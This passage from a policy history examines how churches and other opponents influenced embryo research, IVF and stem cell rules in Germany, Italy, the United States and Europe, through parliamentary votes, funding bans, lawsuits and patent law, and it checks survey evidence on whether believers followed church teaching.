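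The memory of Nazi medicine helps to explain this alliance. Doctors under Hitler sterilised and killed disabled people and experimented on prisoners, and the postwar constitution opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. Fink tested whether legislators were simply anticipating what the constitutional court would allow, and concluded that they were not. The remaining explanation was the Nazi past combined with a public debate conducted in constitutional terms.

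This explanation is plausible, but Fink reached it by elimination. When every general theory fails for one country, whatever is unique to that country looks like the cause, and there is no similar country to test the explanation against. Religion alone explains even less. *The impact of religion on human embryonic stem cell regulations* classes Germany, Britain and the United States all as predominantly Protestant, although their laws differ widely. The churches probably did most to keep the question of human dignity in view, and Germany's history gave people who didn't go to church a reason to agree with them.

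The 1990 Act prevented German scientists from making embryonic stem cells but not from importing them. When a researcher in Bonn applied for public money to work on imported cells, the Bundestag had to decide whether to allow it. It debated cross-party proposals, with members free to vote against their parties. In April 2002 they voted by 360 to 190 to ban imports in general but allow them for important research on cells that had existed before 1 January 2002. The cut-off date was meant to ensure that nobody destroyed an embryo abroad to supply a German laboratory.

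Euchner and Preidel's *Dropping the Curtain* (2018) examines which members of parliament put stem cells, gay marriage and prostitution on the agenda between 1998 and 2002. Catholic members generally avoided raising these subjects, while non-Catholics pushed them forward. When parties relaxed discipline, Catholics became active and proposed restrictions. Being Catholic mattered more than how religious a member was. Half of the "very religious" members sat with secular parties, so a church that relied on the Christian Democrats alone would have missed many of its natural supporters. Euchner and Preidel expected Protestants to act less uniformly because the Protestant church is less hierarchical and takes less explicit positions.

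This difference became important in 2008, when scientists complained that the permitted cells were old and often contaminated, and asked for a later cutoff date. The Catholic bishops opposed any change. Wolfgang Huber, who chaired the council of the Protestant church, was willing to move the date once, and Annette Schavan, the research minister and a prominent lay Catholic, also supported this. The Bundestag voted 346 to 228 to move it to 1 May 2007, but kept the ban on making the cells in Germany. As in Britain, a leading Protestant bishop had made it easier for religious politicians to vote for research.

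### Italy: a victory by staying at home

Italian bishops had more success after their party, the Christian Democrats, collapsed in 1993–94. The church stopped backing any one party and appealed to individual members of parliament across party lines. This went wrong at first, when Catholic members blocked a law on fertility treatment in the late 1990s because they thought regulating it would amount to approving it. Fertility treatment stayed unregulated, and some doctors placed embryos in women past the menopause.

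In 2004 Italy's centre-right government passed Law 40. It limited fertility treatment to infertile heterosexual couples and banned the use of donated eggs and sperm, most embryo freezing, and embryo research. Doctors could create no more than three embryos at a time and had to transfer all of them at once.

Opponents of Italy's fertility treatment law collected enough signatures to force a referendum in June 2005 on repealing its main restrictions. Under Italian rules, a repeal counts only if more than half of eligible voters take part. Cardinal Camillo Ruini, the president of the bishops' conference, urged people not to vote, and Pope Benedict XVI supported him. This was a clever tactic because a "no" vote would have helped to reach the threshold, while abstaining added the church's supporters to everyone who stayed home out of indifference or confusion. About 26 per cent voted, so the repeal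 failed even though roughly nine in ten of them wanted it.

Grzymala-Busse describes the result as the Italian church's one major modern policy success, and notes that it depended on voters' passivity. The 2005 referendum might have failed even without the bishops' call for a boycott. A 2003 referendum on workers' rights, which the bishops had not asked anyone to boycott, also had a turnout of about 26 per cent, and no Italian referendum reached the turnout threshold between 1997 and 2009. The technical questions in 2005 may have discouraged voters too.

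Courts then undid much of this victory. In 2009 Italy's Constitutional Court struck down the limit of three embryos and the duty to transfer them all at once, because these rules could harm women's health. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favor of a couple who carried cystic fibrosis, finding it inconsistent for Italy to forbid them to screen their embryos while allowing them to abort an affected fetus. The Constitutional Court ended the ban on donor eggs and sperm in 2014, and in 2015 it opened embryo screening to fertile couples with serious inherited diseases.

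Italy's ban on embryo research survived. Bristows reports a speaker as saying that Italian courts tend to treat the protection of embryos in science separately from their protection in reproduction. Scientists who wanted to study leftover embryos had a weaker claim than couples, who could show judges how the law had hurt them.

### What decided the outcomes

Organised patients were involved in most of the churches' defeats. In Britain they lobbied before the vote, and in Italy they went to court after it. They also weakened the churches' main advantage, because parents of sick children have a moral claim too, and politicians find it very hard to refuse them in public.

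Unity among churches also mattered, mostly because it denied politicians an excuse to support research. Once Habgood or Huber had said that a Christian could support it, religious legislators could choose either side. United churches did best when they also had secular allies, as in Germany in 1990, or when inaction favoured them, as in Italy in 2005. Inaction did not help Powell's supporters in 1985, because under British procedure it left research legal.

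Churches can still influence ordinary voters more than they influence politicians. Stadelmann and Torgler (2017), in *Voting on Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, compared how Swiss politicians and citizens voted on a bill to allow such research. Party affiliation explained almost all of the politicians' choices. Among citizens, people who seldom or never went to church were over 15 percentage points more likely to accept the bill. But other things being equal, citizens were about 10 percentage points more likely than politicians to support it. Putting the question to the public therefore did not help the bill's opponents.

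Churches have mostly lost influence over time. *Religious Tides* (Budde, Knill and colleagues) argues that religious influence on moral policy rises and then falls. Knill (2014) found that Catholic countries in Western Europe ended up with laws on abortion and same-sex partnerships no stricter than those of Protestant countries, but that Catholicism could slow reform. If the same is true of fertility treatment, delay is a large part of what the churches have won. A delay can be as bad as a ban for the people affected. Italian couples who needed donated eggs or sperm had to pay for treatment abroad or wait ten years for the court's ruling, by which time some of the women would have been too old.

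## Blocking by other means: public funding, lawsuits and patents

European churches won delays by contesting votes in parliament, while opponents of embryo research in the United States won a longer delay with far fewer votes. Congress has never made the research a crime, and privately funded laboratories in most states may still do it. But the federal government, the main funder of American medical research, paid for no work on human IVF between 1975 and 1993, and it still does not pay for research that destroys embryos.

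Public funding for embryo research was easier to block than the research itself. Many people who would not send a scientist to prison for doing the research could accept that taxpayers who regard it as killing should not have to pay for it. Grants also need an official's approval, so opponents often only had to prevent that approval.

### A board that nobody replaced

From August 1975, federal rules barred the health department from funding IVF research until an Ethics Advisory Board had advised the secretary on whether the research was ethically acceptable. The board began work only in 1978. Seven of its 13 members were doctors, and the others included a department-store executive and Richard McCormick, a Jesuit theologian. According to its 1979 report, *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer*, the board started with a single grant application,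 which the department had received in 1977. After Louise Brown was born, the health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the board to examine the whole subject.

The board held 11 public hearings around the country and received more than 2,000 letters, postcards and statements. The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey, in testimony republished in 2021 as *On In Vitro Fertilization*, argued that the United States should never allow IVF. One of his four reasons was that the country did not need another trauma when it was already deeply divided over abortion, including over killing at taxpayers' expense.

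In May 1979 the board held that an embryo deserves "profound respect" (quoted by the National Academies), but not necessarily the full legal and moral rights of a person. It considered research acceptable as long as nobody kept an embryo alive for more than 14 days. For attempts at pregnancy, the egg and sperm had to come from a married couple. The board added that the work remained open to legitimate dispute, and left the department to decide how much, if anything, to spend on it.

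The funding ban lasted 14 more years after Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* predicted it would end soon. Califano left office that summer, and no later secretary approved a grant. In 1980 the department disbanded the board on instructions from the White House science office. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993), a study for Congress, attributes the decision partly to confusion. Policymakers mistakenly thought the new President's Commission would do the same job, although the commission debated broad questions and the board judged particular kinds of research. Congress had also persuaded the department to divert the board's money to the commission.

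The regulation that required the board's approval stayed in force, so the department could not fund IVF research without advice from a body that no longer existed. The department had also broken its own rules by abolishing the board. The NIH estimated that researchers held back more than 100 grant applications between 1980 and 1987 because they knew nobody could approve them. Some of those projects would surely have failed scientific review anyway, so the figure is a better measure of how discouraged researchers were than of how much science the country lost.

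The disbanding seems to have been more a bureaucratic accident than a victory for Ramsey's side, but keeping the board closed was more deliberate. When the Office of Technology Assessment raised the problem in 1988, the department promised a new board and published a charter for it. Nearly 200 people and organisations signed comments, a clear majority in favour. Officials drafted a revised charter in the last days of the Reagan administration, but nobody signed it, and President George H. W. Bush's administration never set up a board. The National Commission had been effective partly because a secretary had to answer its advice in public, whereas the department could refuse a new board by doing nothing and never had to give a reason.

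The government also withheld funding from research with fetal tissue. In 1987 NIH scientists wanted to implant tissue from aborted fetuses in patients with Parkinson's disease. The department suspended funding for such transplants in March 1988 and told the NIH to convene a panel. The panel voted 17 to 4 that funding was acceptable with safeguards, and the NIH director agreed, but in November 1989 the secretary extended the suspension indefinitely. President Clinton lifted it in January 1993, and later that year Congress repealed the requirement for the Ethics Advisory Board's approval.

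### The 1994 panel and the budget rider

The NIH could now fund embryo research but had no guidelines for it, so in January 1994 it appointed a Human Embryo Research Panel. The panel classed possible research as acceptable, unacceptable or in need of further review. It recommended funding studies of embryos left over from IVF and, in a few circumstances, studies that required making embryos for research.

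An advisory committee endorsed the report on 2 December 1994. Within hours Clinton announced that federal money would not pay for making embryos for research, though he accepted most of the other recommendations. Brian and Cook-Deegan think the panel was politically useful to him because he could reject its most disputed idea and appear more cautious than his own experts. His refusal matched the position of the four Warnock dissenters who would have allowed research only on spare embryos.

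It did not satisfy the opponents, and Republicans had won both houses of Congress the month before. In January 1996 Clinton signed a spending bill with a clause by two Republican congressmen, Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi. The Dickey-Wicker amendment bars federal money for creating human embryos for research. It also bars money for research that destroys or discards embryos, or exposes them to more risk than federal rules on human research allow.

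Congress has renewed the Dickey-Wicker amendment every year, under both parties, by attaching it to the bill that funds the health department. A clause attached this way, called a rider, lasts only as long as the budget it belongs to, but this one is hard to remove. A president who dislikes it would have to veto the whole department's budget, and few members of Congress want to force a separate vote on embryos. Since 2015 Congress has used another rider against heritable gene editing, which religious leaders had asked it to ban outright in 1983.

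### President Bush's cut-off date

The amendment did not mention cells taken from embryos that someone else had destroyed. Scientists in Wisconsin used private money to isolate human embryonic stem cells in 1998. The health department's chief lawyer then concluded that the government could not pay for destroying an embryo but could pay for later research on the cells. Snead and Kheriaty (2026), who oppose the research, call this reading "creative" in *HHS Request for Comments regarding Embryonic Stem Cell Research*. But President George W. Bush accepted it as a matter of law.

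On 9 August 2001 Bush announced that federal money could support research only on stem cell lines that already existed on that date. A line is a population of cells that keeps multiplying in the laboratory. Because the cutoff was the day of the announcement, nobody could then destroy an embryo to create a line eligible for federal money. Germany's parliament used the same idea the following year.

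Seventy-eight lines qualified, but only 21 proved usable, because of scientific problems and disputes over ownership. By July 2007 the administration had spent more than $3.7 billion on eligible stem cell research of all kinds, of which $170 million went to embryonic lines. Congress passed bills to allow funding for newer lines in 2006 and 2007, and Bush vetoed both. Opponents of the bills were a minority in both houses, but they needed just over a third of the votes in one house to sustain a veto.

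On the day of his first veto, Bush signed a law against "fetus farming", meaning starting a pregnancy to harvest tissue from the fetus. Both houses had passed it unanimously. Nobody was known to be farming fetuses, so the ban did not stop any known research or treatment.

### How much the policy slowed American research

Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research*, counted 132 papers reporting work with human embryonic stem cells published between 1998 and the end of 2004. American groups produced about a third of the papers in 2002 and about a quarter in 2004, while the total grew quickly. This count can't show that Bush's policy caused the fall in the American share, which might have happened anyway as other countries entered a new field.

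Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, dealt with this problem by using comparison groups. They tracked which later papers cited the ones the field depended on, to measure how much new research was building on the discovery. They compared American with foreign authors before and after 2001, both in this field and in similar areas of biology that the policy did not affect. If American science had been losing ground everywhere, the same decline would have appeared in those other areas.

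American embryonic stem cell research was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level after the policy, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. Scientists at leading universities and those with foreign collaborators accounted for the later recovery. They could find private donors or work with partners abroad who had newer cells. Researchers at less wealthy universities had fewer ways around the rule.

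The estimate depends on how well the comparison areas match, and it may include some effect of patents, because the University of Wisconsin's patent foundation held American patents on the cells and placed conditions on their use that foreign scientists could often avoid. Still, the design is much better than a simple count, and it is believable that the policy caused a sharp delay of a few years and left the field more concentrated.

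The restriction prompted others to fund the research. In November 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in state bonds for stem cell research, giving priority to work the federal government would not support. Earlier that year a Harvard group had announced 17 new embryonic lines made without federal money. The policy kept federal taxpayers from funding the destruction of embryos, as Bush had promised, but it did not stop scientists from destroying them, and there is much less evidence that it protected embryos.

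### From Obama's reversal to the 2026 pause

President Obama withdrew Bush's restrictions on 9 March 2009. New NIH guidelines allowed funding for research on stem cell lines from embryos that had been created for reproduction and then donated. They excluded lines from embryos made for research, because there was no public consensus in favour. Clinton's 1994 refusal therefore stayed in place even under a president who wanted to expand the research. The Dickey-Wicker amendment also stayed in force, so researchers still had to make new lines with non-federal money.

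By January 2026 the NIH had approved 503 embryonic stem cell lines. On 23 January the NIH (2026) paused its review of new lines and asked the public whether other methods could replace embryonic stem cells. Scientists may keep using the approved lines. The NIH noted that it had approved no new line since December 2023 and that interest in alternatives was growing. The main alternative is the induced pluripotent stem cell, an ordinary body cell that scientists reprogramme to behave like an embryonic one.

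Opponents saw a chance to end this funding altogether. Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research* (2026) reported that 23 members of Congress had written to the NIH asking it to do so. One of them was Roger Wicker, now a senator, whose budget clause dated from thirty years earlier. The National Catholic Bioethics Center (NCBC, 2026) and three other Catholic bodies rejected any calculation that would sacrifice embryos to improve other people's lives, and also disputed the promised benefits.

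That second argument can be checked against evidence. Snead and Kheriaty report that no country had fully approved a treatment made from embryonic stem cells by April 2026, while Japan had authorised treatments made from reprogrammed cells. The International Society for Stem Cell Research replied that late-stage trials of embryonic cells were under way in the United States for type 1 diabetes and Parkinson's disease, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* (2026). The lack of a fully approved treatment after 28 years is a fair reason for doubt, but a weaker one while large trials are still running.

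The society also argued that new restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", because federal money already can't pay for that. This is true for the 503 approved lines but less clear for new ones, since a laboratory may be more willing to make a line if federally funded scientists can then use it. Bush's cut-off date was meant to remove that incentive. The NIH appears to have made no further decision by early December 2026.

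Opponents of fetal tissue research have gone further. President Trump's first administration restricted funding in 2019, and a new ethics board advised against 13 of the 14 proposals it saw in 2020, according to Ropes & Gray's *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026). The Biden administration reversed the restrictions in 2021. On 22 January 2026 the NIH (2026) stopped funding any research that uses tissue from elective abortions. Research using tissue from miscarriages remains eligible, though scientists say this tissue is often of no use for their studies. Older cell lines grown from fetal tissue are also exempt, as the San Mateo Daily Journal reported.

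The decision affected few people, since the NIH had funded only 77 projects with fetal tissue in fiscal year 2024. Officials presented the change mainly as a way to improve the science. The health department was more open about its motives when it extended the rule to all its agencies the next day, naming "the sanctity of human life" among its reasons (HHS, 2026). According to *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research* (Ertelt, 2026), an article on an anti-abortion news site, the defence department adopted a similar ban in October, which runs until October 2028.

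One protection has survived all these reversals. NIH's *Human Fetal Tissue Research*, part of its grants policy, excludes research on transplanting fetal tissue into patients from its definition because the NIH law of 1993 covers that research. Presidents have imposed and lifted the other restrictions on their own, so opponents win and lose them whenever the presidency changes party.

### Fertility clinics without a federal regulator

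The NIH enforced its gene therapy rules through the conditions attached to federal grants. When the government refused to fund IVF research, it also gave up this means of controlling it.

The first American IVF baby was born in December 1981 in Norfolk, Virginia, and patients' fees paid for the field's growth. By the early 2020s American clinics performed more than 400,000 treatment cycles a year. A 1992 federal law requires clinics to report their success rates, but the government can do little more than publish the names of those that don't. Federal agencies also set standards for screening donated eggs and sperm. No federal body licenses clinics as Britain's HFEA does, and no federal law limits how many embryos a doctor may place in a patient.

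In 2009 a Californian woman gave birth to octuplets after her doctor transferred 12 embryos. That was far more than his profession's guidelines advised, but the guidelines were voluntary. California's medical board took away his licence in 2011.

Private researchers had the same freedom. In July 2001 a clinic in Norfolk announced that it had made embryos specifically to obtain stem cells. Clinton had refused to fund such work in 1994, but it was legal, and the clinic did not need a federal grant.

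The funding ban does not explain all of this. American states, rather than the federal government, have traditionally supervised doctors, and many fertility specialists did not want a regulator. Abortion politics also made Congress reluctant to legislate, and some opponents of IVF feared, as Italian Catholics did, that regulating it would mean approving it. But the countries that supervised embryo research most closely had generally allowed some of it first. By blocking government funding, opponents also lost their best chance of getting the government to inspect the work.

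In 2004 Bush's Council on Bioethics proposed rules for assisted reproduction and embryo research, including limits on what anyone could do with an embryo. In Relias Media's *Federal ethics council releases report on ART*, Sandel, a Harvard philosopher and council member, described the rules as a possible compromise on stem cell funding. Many people feared that allowing some research would lead to embryo farms, and he thought clear legal limits would answer those fears. Congress did almost nothing with the proposals apart from passing the fetus farming law.

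### Lawsuits: a review instead of a ruling

Jeremy Rifkin's best-known lawsuit sought to stop a field trial of bacteria engineered to reduce frost damage. Some bacteria that live on leaves carry a protein that helps ice crystals form, so plants freeze at temperatures they could otherwise survive. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, removed the gene for this protein and planned to spray the altered bacteria, nicknamed "ice-minus", on potato plants, where they would crowd out the natural kind. The RAC and the NIH director approved the trial in 1983. It would have been the first authorised release of genetically engineered organisms into the open.

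Rifkin's Foundation on Economic Trends sued that September. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before they take it, and the foundation argued that the NIH had not done so. A judge stopped the experiment in May 1984, and the appeals court mostly agreed in February 1985, in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*. It found that the NIH had hardly considered what would happen if the bacteria spread beyond the field. The experiment had to wait for a proper assessment, but the court lifted the judge's wider order against other releases.

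Rifkin also had moral objections to engineering living things, but under the environmental law the judges considered only whether the agency had adequately assessed the experiment's environmental effects. Once it had, the experiment could go ahead. In April 1987 a company sprayed ice-minus bacteria on strawberries in California, and Lindow's team sprayed its potatoes days later. Vandals damaged both plots. No company ever brought the product to market.

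The suit delayed the work by more than three years and made environmental review a normal part of releasing engineered organisms. Agencies were already arguing over who should regulate such releases, so some review would have come without Rifkin. It probably came sooner and was more thorough because agencies now knew that a court could stop them. Rifkin's suit against Rosenberg's gene-marking trial only delayed it.

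Opponents of embryonic stem cell research later tried to use the Dickey-Wicker amendment in court. American courts hear a case only if the disputed action directly harms the person suing, a requirement called standing. A Christian adoption agency joined the suit against Obama's policy on behalf of frozen embryos. The courts rejected it as a plaintiff but accepted two scientists who worked with adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, because more money for embryonic research meant more competition for their own grants.

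Opponents of embryonic stem cell research won for a few weeks in August 2010, when a federal judge ruled that research on embryonic cells could not be separated from the destruction of the embryos, and the NIH froze new grants. The appeals court suspended the order in September and overturned it in April 2011 by two votes to one. The majority thought the amendment barring federal funds for research in which embryos are destroyed was ambiguous, and the government's reading of it reasonable. The opponents' moral objection was to complicity in destroying embryos, but the judges decided the case on the meaning of the word "research".

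### Patents: the American appeal and the European clause

In 1980 the religious secretaries had asked Congress to revise the patent laws, and their successors tried again in 1995. On 18 May about 180 leaders of some 80 religious groups, including Catholic bishops, Southern Baptists, Jews and Muslims, issued a Joint Appeal against patents on human and animal life. Rifkin was again an organiser, along with the United Methodist Church. The signers declared that humans and animals are creations of God and should not be patented as inventions.

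The appeal was narrower than the 1983 resolution because it opposed ownership but not research. Biotechnology companies replied that a gene patent does not give anyone ownership of a person. They said it only lets the holder stop others from making or selling an isolated piece of DNA for a limited time, and that investors would not fund new drugs without it. The signers could answer that treating part of a human being as a product was wrong in itself, whatever the legal details. Congress never voted on the question.

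American patent law also gave the signers no legal route. Under the Patent Act, an invention must be new, useful and not obvious. When the Supreme Court allowed the patent on an oil-eating bacterium in 1980, it said that fears about genetic engineering were a matter for Congress. In 2004 Congress adopted a rider against patents on human organisms, but this mostly confirmed the patent office's existing practice. In 2013, in a case brought by doctors, patients and researchers, the Supreme Court ended patents on isolated natural genes, ruling that nobody had invented them.

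The European Patent Convention of 1973 forbids patents on inventions whose commercial use would offend morality or *ordre public* (the basic principles of public order). In March 1995, the European Parliament rejected a draft EU law on biotechnology patents by 240 votes to 188, partly for ethical reasons. Supporters then needed a new text that Parliament would accept. The resulting 1998 directive allows patents on isolated genes but forbids them on several other things, including cloning human beings, changing the human germ line, and using human embryos "for industrial or commercial purposes".

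This gave critics a test that judges could apply. Courts are hard to persuade that a patent offends morality in general, since judges don't like to declare what a whole continent believes. After 1998 a critic needed to show only that an invention used embryos commercially. Critics also didn't need a competing product, since anyone may oppose a European patent in the first nine months after it is granted. In Germany, anyone may later ask a court to cancel one. In the United States, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog lost a challenge to one of Wisconsin's stem cell patents at the patent office, and in 2014 an appeals court refused to hear its appeal because the patent had not directly harmed the group.

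The environmental organisation Greenpeace brought the most important European case. It asked the German courts to cancel a German patent held by Oliver Brüstle, the Bonn scientist whose grant application had led to the Bundestag's stem cell vote in 2002. The patent covered a way to make nerve cells from embryonic stem cells, for treating diseases such as Parkinson's. The courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive meant by an embryo.

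The court answered in October 2011, in *Brüstle v Greenpeace*. It said it was interpreting a law, not deciding a medical or ethical question. It held that a human egg counts as an embryo once it is fertilised, as does an unfertilised egg that scientists have induced to start developing, by cloning or by a chemical or electrical trigger. It also ruled that an invention cannot be patented if making it requires destroying embryos at any stage, even if the destruction happened long before and the patent does not mention it.

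This was close to the Catholic view of when protection should begin, and broader than anything churches had won from the British or American legislatures. Many scientists feared that companies would leave Europe. But the ruling did not make any research illegal. Anyone can use an unpatented method, so the judgment made embryonic stem cells less profitable but did not necessarily reduce the number of scientists working with them. In 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice also let Brüstle keep a version of his patent that excluded cells obtained by destroying embryos.

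The court narrowed its definition in December 2014. The American company International Stem Cell Corporation wanted British patents on cells from unfertilised eggs that it had stimulated to divide. Such an egg cannot grow into a baby, because it lacks genetic instructions that normally come from sperm. The court ruled that an egg is not an embryo if it has no inherent capacity to develop into a human being, and left national courts to decide whether the science showed that these eggs lacked that capacity. Companies could now look for methods that fell outside the definition.

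Campaigners also tried to extend the 2011 ruling to public money. A petition called One of Us, with strong Catholic support, collected more than 1.7 million valid signatures asking the EU to stop funding work that destroys embryos or depends on their destruction. The European Commission refused to propose legislation in May 2014, and the EU's courts upheld the refusal in 2018 and 2019. The Commission kept its existing policy, under which the EU funds research on embryonic stem cells but not the destruction of embryos to obtain them.

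## Whether believers followed their churches on contraception and IVF

A church can tell its own members how to live without a parliamentary majority, a grant rule or a court order, so its influence ought to be strongest over them. Decades of surveys make it possible to check whether they followed its teaching.

### An archbishop asks for a new crime

In 1945 Geoffrey Fisher, the Archbishop of Canterbury, appointed a commission on artificial insemination. Its 1948 report urged the government to consider making donor insemination a crime. Andrew (2016), in *The Reluctant Stork*, a history of British fertility treatment, gives the commission's reasons. It held that marriage is an exclusive union and that a donor brings a third person into it. Couples who registered the husband as the father committed a crime by making a false statement. Children of the same donor might unknowingly marry each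 other. The commission also feared that family obligations would weaken once people could not be sure who their relatives were.

One member, Walter Matthews, the Dean of St Paul's, dissented. He disliked the idea of artificial insemination but thought "one should be cautious in adding to the list of deadly sins". He doubted that anyone could enforce a ban, and pointed out that the evidence suggested artificial insemination made marriages happier.

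Fisher intended the report for doctors, lawyers and theologians, so it was more a request to the state than an instruction to churchgoers. The government did not appoint a committee, under Lord Feversham, until 1958, after a Scottish judge had ruled that donor insemination was not adultery. According to a law review article, *The Report of the Feversham Committee* (1960), 14 of the 30 organisations that gave both written and oral evidence were religious bodies and six were medical or scientific. The religious witnesses all objected to donor insemination. The committee also wanted to discourage it, but concluded in 1960 that the state should not try "to impose a uniform morality by means of the criminal law".

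By then Fisher had given way. When the committee interviewed him in December 1959, he did not think that doing nothing was a very high moral line, but he accepted it because the Church could go on condemning donor insemination as "a bad practice". Two years later a peer asked what had become of the committee's recommendations, and the government planned no early legislation (Hansard, 1962).

Donor insemination became more common. *Nobody's Baby* (Halilidie Smith, 1960) cites the Feversham report's figure of about a hundred donor births a year. According to Graham, a British Medical Association committee recommended in 1973 that the National Health Service offer donor insemination at a limited number of centres. In January 1988 a minister told the House of Lords that 1,500 to 2,000 children a year were thought to be born this way (Hansard).

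Some believers did avoid donor insemination. Two of the few doctors who offered it in the 1950s told the Feversham committee that they rarely saw Catholic patients unless the couple were prepared to leave the Church. This was an impression, not a count, but it suggests that a clear prohibition could still influence what believers did. Fisher also thought that ordinary churchgoers, most of whom would never need the treatment, disliked it more than their leaders did.

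Anglican bishops now ask for much less. In the June 2026 debate on fertility law, the Bishop of Chelmsford asked for patients to keep the right to consent to each research project that uses their embryos, and for full public consultation before any new law (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Chelmsford speaks in debate on fertility treatments*, 2026).

### Helping conception and replacing it

The Catholic Church's prohibitions on contraception and IVF come from one principle about sex in marriage. In *Humanae Vitae*, Paul VI (1968) taught that sex has two meanings, uniting the couple and making new life possible, and that nobody may deliberately separate them. Contraception keeps the union but removes the possibility of a child, so he ruled it out. He allowed couples with good reasons for spacing births to limit sex to infertile days, because in his view they were using a natural cycle, not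 obstructing one.

The most important objection was that a marriage as a whole should be open to children, even if each separate act was not. Paul VI considered this argument and rejected it, insisting that "each and every marital act" be open to children. He also set aside the conclusions of a papal commission that included married couples, partly because its members had not fully agreed and partly because some of their reasoning departed from settled teaching. Most of the commission had favoured a change, and many Catholics expected one after this leaked in 1967.

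In 1987 the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith applied the same principle to fertility treatment. Its *Respect for Human Life*, better known by its Latin title *Donum Vitae*, permits techniques that help intercourse to achieve conception and forbids those that replace it. It forbids IVF because IVF produces a child without the sexual act, the reverse of contraception. The Congregation held that a child should be the fruit of the parents' love and not the product of a technician's work, which gives doctors a kind of control over the child that is incompatible with equal dignity. It also held that marriage gives a couple no right to a child, because a child is not something anyone can have a right to.

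The doctrine therefore rules out IVF even in what the Congregation called the "simple case", in which a married couple use their own egg and sperm and no embryo dies. Many Catholics stopped agreeing at this point. *The reception of the Instruction Donum vitae* describes theologians who accepted the ban on donors but not the ban on IVF between husband and wife. Their difficulty was much the same as the one over contraception. If a loving marriage is the right setting for a child, it is hard to see why a laboratory stage makes the conception wrong.

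The second Catholic argument concerns embryos, which the Church believes deserve the respect due to a person from conception. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Dignitas Personae* (2008) notes that about a third of women who tried IVF had a baby, and that the number of embryos lost was extremely high. To the standard objection that many embryos also die after ordinary intercourse, it replies that in IVF people often foresee and intend the losses. This answer is persuasive for embryos that clinics discard after testing or leave in freezers, because somebody chose that outcome. It is much weaker for embryos that fail to implant after a doctor transfers them in the hope of a birth.

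The Congregation found no acceptable solution for embryos already frozen. It ruled out using them for research or giving them to infertile couples, and had reservations even about adopting them purely to save their lives. But it approved a good deal of fertility medicine, including hormone treatment, surgery for endometriosis and the repair of blocked fallopian tubes, because these let a couple conceive through intercourse.

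### What Catholics did

American Catholics were already abandoning the rule on contraception before Paul VI restated it in his 1968 encyclical. Using national surveys of married women, the demographers Charles Westoff and Larry Bumpass reported in *Science* in 1973 that the share of Catholic wives who had turned to methods the Church forbids rose from 30 per cent in 1955 to 51 per cent in 1965 and 68 per cent in 1970. The pill, which went on sale in 1960, explains part of the rise. The figures don't show that the encyclical slowed it.

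Later data show the same pattern. Researchers at the Guttmacher Institute, which supports abortion rights, analysed a government survey of 7,356 women carried out between 2006 and 2008. Of the Catholic women who had ever had sex, 98 per cent had at some time used a method other than natural family planning. That figure includes even women who used one briefly, so a better guide to current behaviour is that only about 2 per cent of the Catholic women trying to avoid pregnancy relied on natural methods.

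Catholics did not all receive the same guidance either. Weeks after the encyclical, Canada's bishops said that people who had honestly tried but failed to follow it could in good conscience choose the course that seemed right to them. The priest and sociologist Andrew Greeley blamed the encyclical for lasting damage, including the fall in weekly Mass attendance in the United States from 71 per cent in 1963 to 50 per cent in 1974. Protestant attendance held fairly steady over those years, which supports his claim, but the Catholic Church was also changing its worship and much else at the time.

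Opinion on IVF is now almost the same as opinion on contraception. The Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be ‘More Inclusive’* (2025) reports what 1,787 American Catholics said their church should allow.

| US Catholics, February 2025 | Church should allow birth control | Church should allow IVF |
|---|---|---|
| All | 84% | 83% |
| Attend Mass weekly | 72% | 71% |
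| Attend less often | 90% | 88% |

Regular worshippers, who make up only about three in ten American Catholics, are more likely to accept the teaching, but most of them want it changed. Religion Unplugged's *Most Catholics Across The Americas Want The Church To Allow Birth Control* reports similar majorities in favor of allowing birth control in six Latin American countries.

### Alabama and the Southern Baptists

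Most American Protestants had no settled teaching on IVF until the courts forced them to address it. In 2020 a patient wandered into the storage room of a fertility clinic in Mobile, Alabama, picked up some frozen embryos and dropped them. Three couples sued under an 1872 law on the wrongful death of a child. On 16 February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that the law covered embryos outside the womb, and the chief justice quoted the Bible and Christian theologians in a separate opinion.

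The ruling gave opponents of embryo destruction as much as they could have hoped for legally, but it lasted less than three weeks. Several clinics stopped treatment for fear of being sued, and patients in the middle of their cycles went to the state capitol to plead with legislators. On 6 March the Republican governor signed a law protecting clinics and patients from civil and criminal liability for the loss of embryos during IVF. The state House had passed it by 81 votes to 12 and the state Senate by 29 to 1. Legislators left open whether an embryo is a child. In a national poll that month, 67 per cent disagreed with the court and 15 per cent agreed (Russell 2024, *Four in Five Americans Say IVF Should Be Legal*).

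That June the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on IVF. It called on members to use only reproductive technologies consistent with an embryo's right to life, to take particular care over how many embryos they create, and to consider adopting frozen ones. It also asked the government to restrain practices that violate embryos' dignity, though it did not condemn IVF outright. The convention thus adopted the Catholic argument about embryo loss but not the one about replacing intercourse.

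Their own constituency did not clearly agree with them. Two months earlier, the Pew Research Center (2024) had surveyed 8,709 American adults, of whom 70 per cent called access to IVF a good thing, 8 per cent called it a bad thing and the rest were unsure. According to The Baptist Record, 63 per cent of white evangelicals in the survey called it a good thing. The newspaper also reports that 63 per cent of Americans who attend services every week consider IVF morally acceptable, while 25 per cent consider it wrong. There is little evidence yet on whether Southern Baptist couples now create fewer embryos.

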